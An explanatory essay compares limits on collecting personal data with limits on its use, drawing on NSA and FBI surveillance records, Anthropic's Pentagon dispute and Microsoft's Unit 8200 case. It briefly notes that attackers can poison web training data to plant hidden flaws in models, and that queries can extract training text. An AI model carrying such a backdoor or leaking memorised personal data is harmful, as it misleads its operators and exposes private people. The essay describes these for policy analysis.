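In May 2014 President Obama's council of science advisers published *Big Data and Privacy*, which urged the government to focus more on how people use data and less on its collection and analysis. The advisers thought asking for consent had failed because hardly anyone reads privacy notices. They also argued the harm comes when someone acts on the data, for example by refusing a loan. The group that wrote the report included Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, whose companies stood to gain from this advice.

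Mundie had made his own case in Foreign Affairs that spring. He argued that companies and governments already collected so much data that limits on collection would come too late, and that such limits would also prevent useful research nobody could foresee. He proposed putting each piece of personal data in an electronic "wrapper" that stated its permitted uses. A program would need approval to open the wrapper, and auditors would check the programs. A cancer researcher might then be able to open a hospital record that an immigration officer could not. The weakness is that a government can order whoever grants the approvals to grant one. An officer who can read an address on a screen can also copy it.

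Many privacy laws give extra protection to categories of data such as health and religion. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that these categories no longer make sense because software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. A year of grocery receipts, for example, may show that a family keeps kosher. Solove concludes that the law should focus on harm and risk instead of the type of data. His argument works better against laws like Oregon's, which single out precise location, than against minimization, which also covers grocery receipts.

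### The case against relying on it

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in Slate in 2014 that regulating only use would let companies collect whatever they liked, and outsiders could not see what they did with it. He also expected companies to challenge use rules in court as violations of free speech. Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, also law professors, argued in 2020 that data protection law makes mass processing seem normal, because a company that follows the procedures can keep collecting data.

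Limits on collection are easier to check than limits on use. A researcher can install a weather app and watch what it transmits, but can't watch an analyst search a database. Limits on use also have to hold for as long as the data exists. If a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each year, it has a 36% chance of surviving for twenty years. A new government can repeal a limit on collection just as easily, but the repeal exposes only records created afterward.

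Limits on use can be revoked quickly, as the rules on AI in American national security show. In 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum and a framework that limited how agencies could use AI on the data they held, including data they had bought. The Trump administration rescinded both on June 5, 2026, but the agencies kept the data. Faiza Patel points out that the replacement requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law but gives no details of how agencies should ensure it.

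### When agencies police themselves

After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. From 2006 a secret court allowed this on the condition that analysts search only for numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. In early 2009 the court learned that an automated alert system had been checking new records against 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this central safeguard "has never functioned effectively". In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies instead of relying on a better rule for searches.

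The FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026, give a more hopeful example. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, including to search for people who had protested after the police killing of George Floyd. The FBI then changed its software so that agents had to choose to include this data in a search, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in 2024. One hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million of the earlier searches, but the fall was very large even without them. A use limit can work if software enforces it and a court reviews the logs.

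Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, would make such conditions a requirement for getting the data in the first place. They are concerned with police acquiring records in bulk, without any reason to suspect the people in them. They want this to stop until it meets five conditions:

- A democratically accountable body has authorized it.
- The public knows that it is happening, even if some details stay secret.
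- The agency has shown that it serves public safety.
- Safeguards limit the harm, including rules on discrimination, minimization and retention.
- Courts can review whether it is constitutional.

Friedman and Citron derive these conditions from what Congress did after earlier scandals, and they accept that the police need some digital tools because so much crime has moved online. Their proposal falls between the two sides of the debate. It lets companies collect data but requires the government to justify itself before obtaining it, when a refusal can still prevent the government from getting the records.

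The requirement to prove that the data helps could be the hardest to meet. In 2014 a federal privacy board reviewed the phone records program and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Most purchases of phone location data would probably fail several of the requirements, because agencies buy the data without specific authorization from Congress and usually in secret.

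Congress can also struggle to enforce its decisions. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to search many databases for signs of terrorism. National Journal reported in 2006 that some of the work had continued under other names in the classified budget.

### Anthropic's two refusals

A software supplier can also limit how its product is used. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms and how the relationship broke down. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous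 warfare.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

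In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. At a meeting on February 24 he told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

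Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military's Maven targeting system was using Claude. Anthropic's two restrictions did not prevent this use, because the surveillance ban protected only Americans and people still ordered the strikes.

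### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's case was partly about who should decide how the military uses Anthropic's products. In a memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank close to Trump, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and claimed only the right not to provide a product for two uses.

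Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and said the company had demanded a role in approving operations. The evidence for both claims was weak. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what users type into it. The claim about approving operations came from a December 2025 meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions.

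If Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude, it also couldn't stop the Pentagon from using it to watch Americans, or find out that this was happening. The restrictions on use therefore depended on the Pentagon following them and on someone leaking the violation if it didn't.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government, denied the company a fair process, and misused the first law. She noted that on March 4, just after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. MeriTalk reports that her order permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

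The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the second law in May. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing, one judge saw no evidence of maliciousness (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

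On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, holding that malice wasn't necessary. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. The majority took "manipulate" to mean simply to control skillfully and "deny" to mean to decline to grant, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deliberate subversion, and warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

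CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's warning is hard to dismiss. If the ruling stands, a supplier that puts a limit on surveillance in its contract risks losing the business of the Pentagon and other military contractors. Anthropic made this argument when it asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November.

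### What the other companies accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon says existing law and policy make such a ban unnecessary.

How much either assurance protects people depends on whether "surveillance" includes analyzing data that the government has bought. Patel thinks the Pentagon doesn't count it. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history. If buying and analyzing those records is lawful, "any lawful use" permits using a model to search them for everyone who might join a protest.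 A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" might not prevent this unless the contract says the ban covers purchased data.

The effect on the people in the database is the same even if the courts agree that agencies need no warrant to buy data. The military's past also gives some reason to doubt its assurances. According to Patel, an Army intelligence program kept files on at least 100,000 Americans during the Vietnam War and infiltrated civil rights and antiwar groups.

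Anthropic's restriction would have covered a gap in the law, but it protected people only from Anthropic's own product, which the Pentagon replaced.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft enforced its terms against a foreign military when it disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services, seven weeks after The Guardian's August 2025 article on Unit 8200's archive of phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere in the world.

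The decision came too late to affect the archive. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official told reporters that the army's operational capabilities had not suffered. Microsoft also kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

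The withdrawal still had some value. The unit had to move an enormous archive in a hurry and lost access to some AI services, and other cloud companies now know that such a contract can become a scandal. But Microsoft learned from journalists what the unit was storing, because it promises customers not to look at their content and so couldn't check for itself. That promise also protects hospitals and dissidents who use Azure, and Microsoft couldn't easily drop it for one customer.

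Anthropic and Microsoft each sold to a military that could switch to another supplier, and neither company could see how the military used its product. A supplier's refusal would matter more if every capable supplier refused, or if the law required them to refuse.

### Keeping personal data and military AI apart

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) propose combining the two approaches for foundation models, general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from the models' training data, which is a limit on collection. They also think it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems, which is a limit on use.

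Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies train commercial models on personal data, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from brokers.
2. That data is useful for surveillance and targeting, so the models connect commercial data to target lists.
3. Adversaries can extract training data by querying a model, and no existing method reliably prevents this.
4. Nobody can trace all the data and labor that went into a commercial model, so an enemy could have planted flaws in it.

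The first premise is plainly true. The third is also true, but an army that wants a particular person's address would do better to buy it than to extract it from a model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training text, some of which contained people's contact details, but they could not choose whose details came out. Models also memorize text better the more often it appears in the training data, so they have probably memorized much less about a private person than about a celebrity.

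The second premise is the weakest, because a model doesn't need to have trained on a person's data. The user can supply the records when asking the question. Lermen and colleagues gave their software people's forum posts, and ICE's ELITE tool extracts addresses from documents. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models the Reddit comments of 520 people and asked for facts such as each person's age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time.

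Such a model needs to know that people who mention a particular tram line probably live in a certain city, which it can learn from newspapers and timetables. A developer could also replace every real name and address in the training text with an invented one, and the model would still learn how to read a criminal record. Removing personal data from training would therefore keep a chatbot from repeating people's details, but it would hardly reduce an agency's ability to search records it already has.

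Training on personal data matters more for specialized systems. The NSA's SKYNET program had to learn from the records of known couriers, and Lavender had to learn from those of known militants. But the military supplied those examples itself, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Lavender and the other Israeli systems are not foundation models.

The fourth premise is less about privacy, but it is a strong argument for caution. Researchers have shown that an attacker can insert harmful examples into the huge web datasets that developers use. A model with a hidden flaw could select the wrong people or miss intended targets. This concern applies to every commercial supplier, including the eight that the Pentagon signed up in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

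A military that builds its own model instead may use more personal data. The Israeli army's planned chatbot, for example, learned Arabic partly from intercepted conversations. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves warn that military-only models would still make mistakes and leak training data. Their less prominent suggestion to extend data minimization to cover transfers of personal data to intelligence agencies may be their most useful one for preventing mass targeting, because it would keep records away from the model when someone uses it.

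### Which limit works against whom?

The table compares the options against the four kinds of targeter.

| Targeter | Limits on collection | Legal limits on use | A supplier's contract terms | Keeping personal data out of commercial models, and those models out of the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | Work if the law defines the purpose narrowly | Work if a regulator can inspect the firm's systems | Help only if the supplier can detect misuse | Does little, since the firm can give its own records to a model |
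| A government that obeys its laws | Reduce what it can buy, but not the files it needs to run services | Work best here, especially if a court checks in advance | Can fill gaps in the law until the government changes supplier | Could deny the military its best tools for analyzing records |
| A government that changes or ignores its laws | Past records stay deleted, but it can order new collection | Fail once it repeals or ignores them | Can cause delay, but the government may punish the supplier | Fails if the government can seize a model or build one |
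| A foreign army | Reduce what it can buy, steal or capture, but not what it intercepts | Don't bind it | Matter only if it depends on a foreign supplier | Does little, since it can download a model |

Limits on use clearly work better for records that a lawful government needs anyway, such as Medicaid enrollees' addresses. Limits on collection are better suited to the location histories a weather app gathers, because foreign buyers can get those too.
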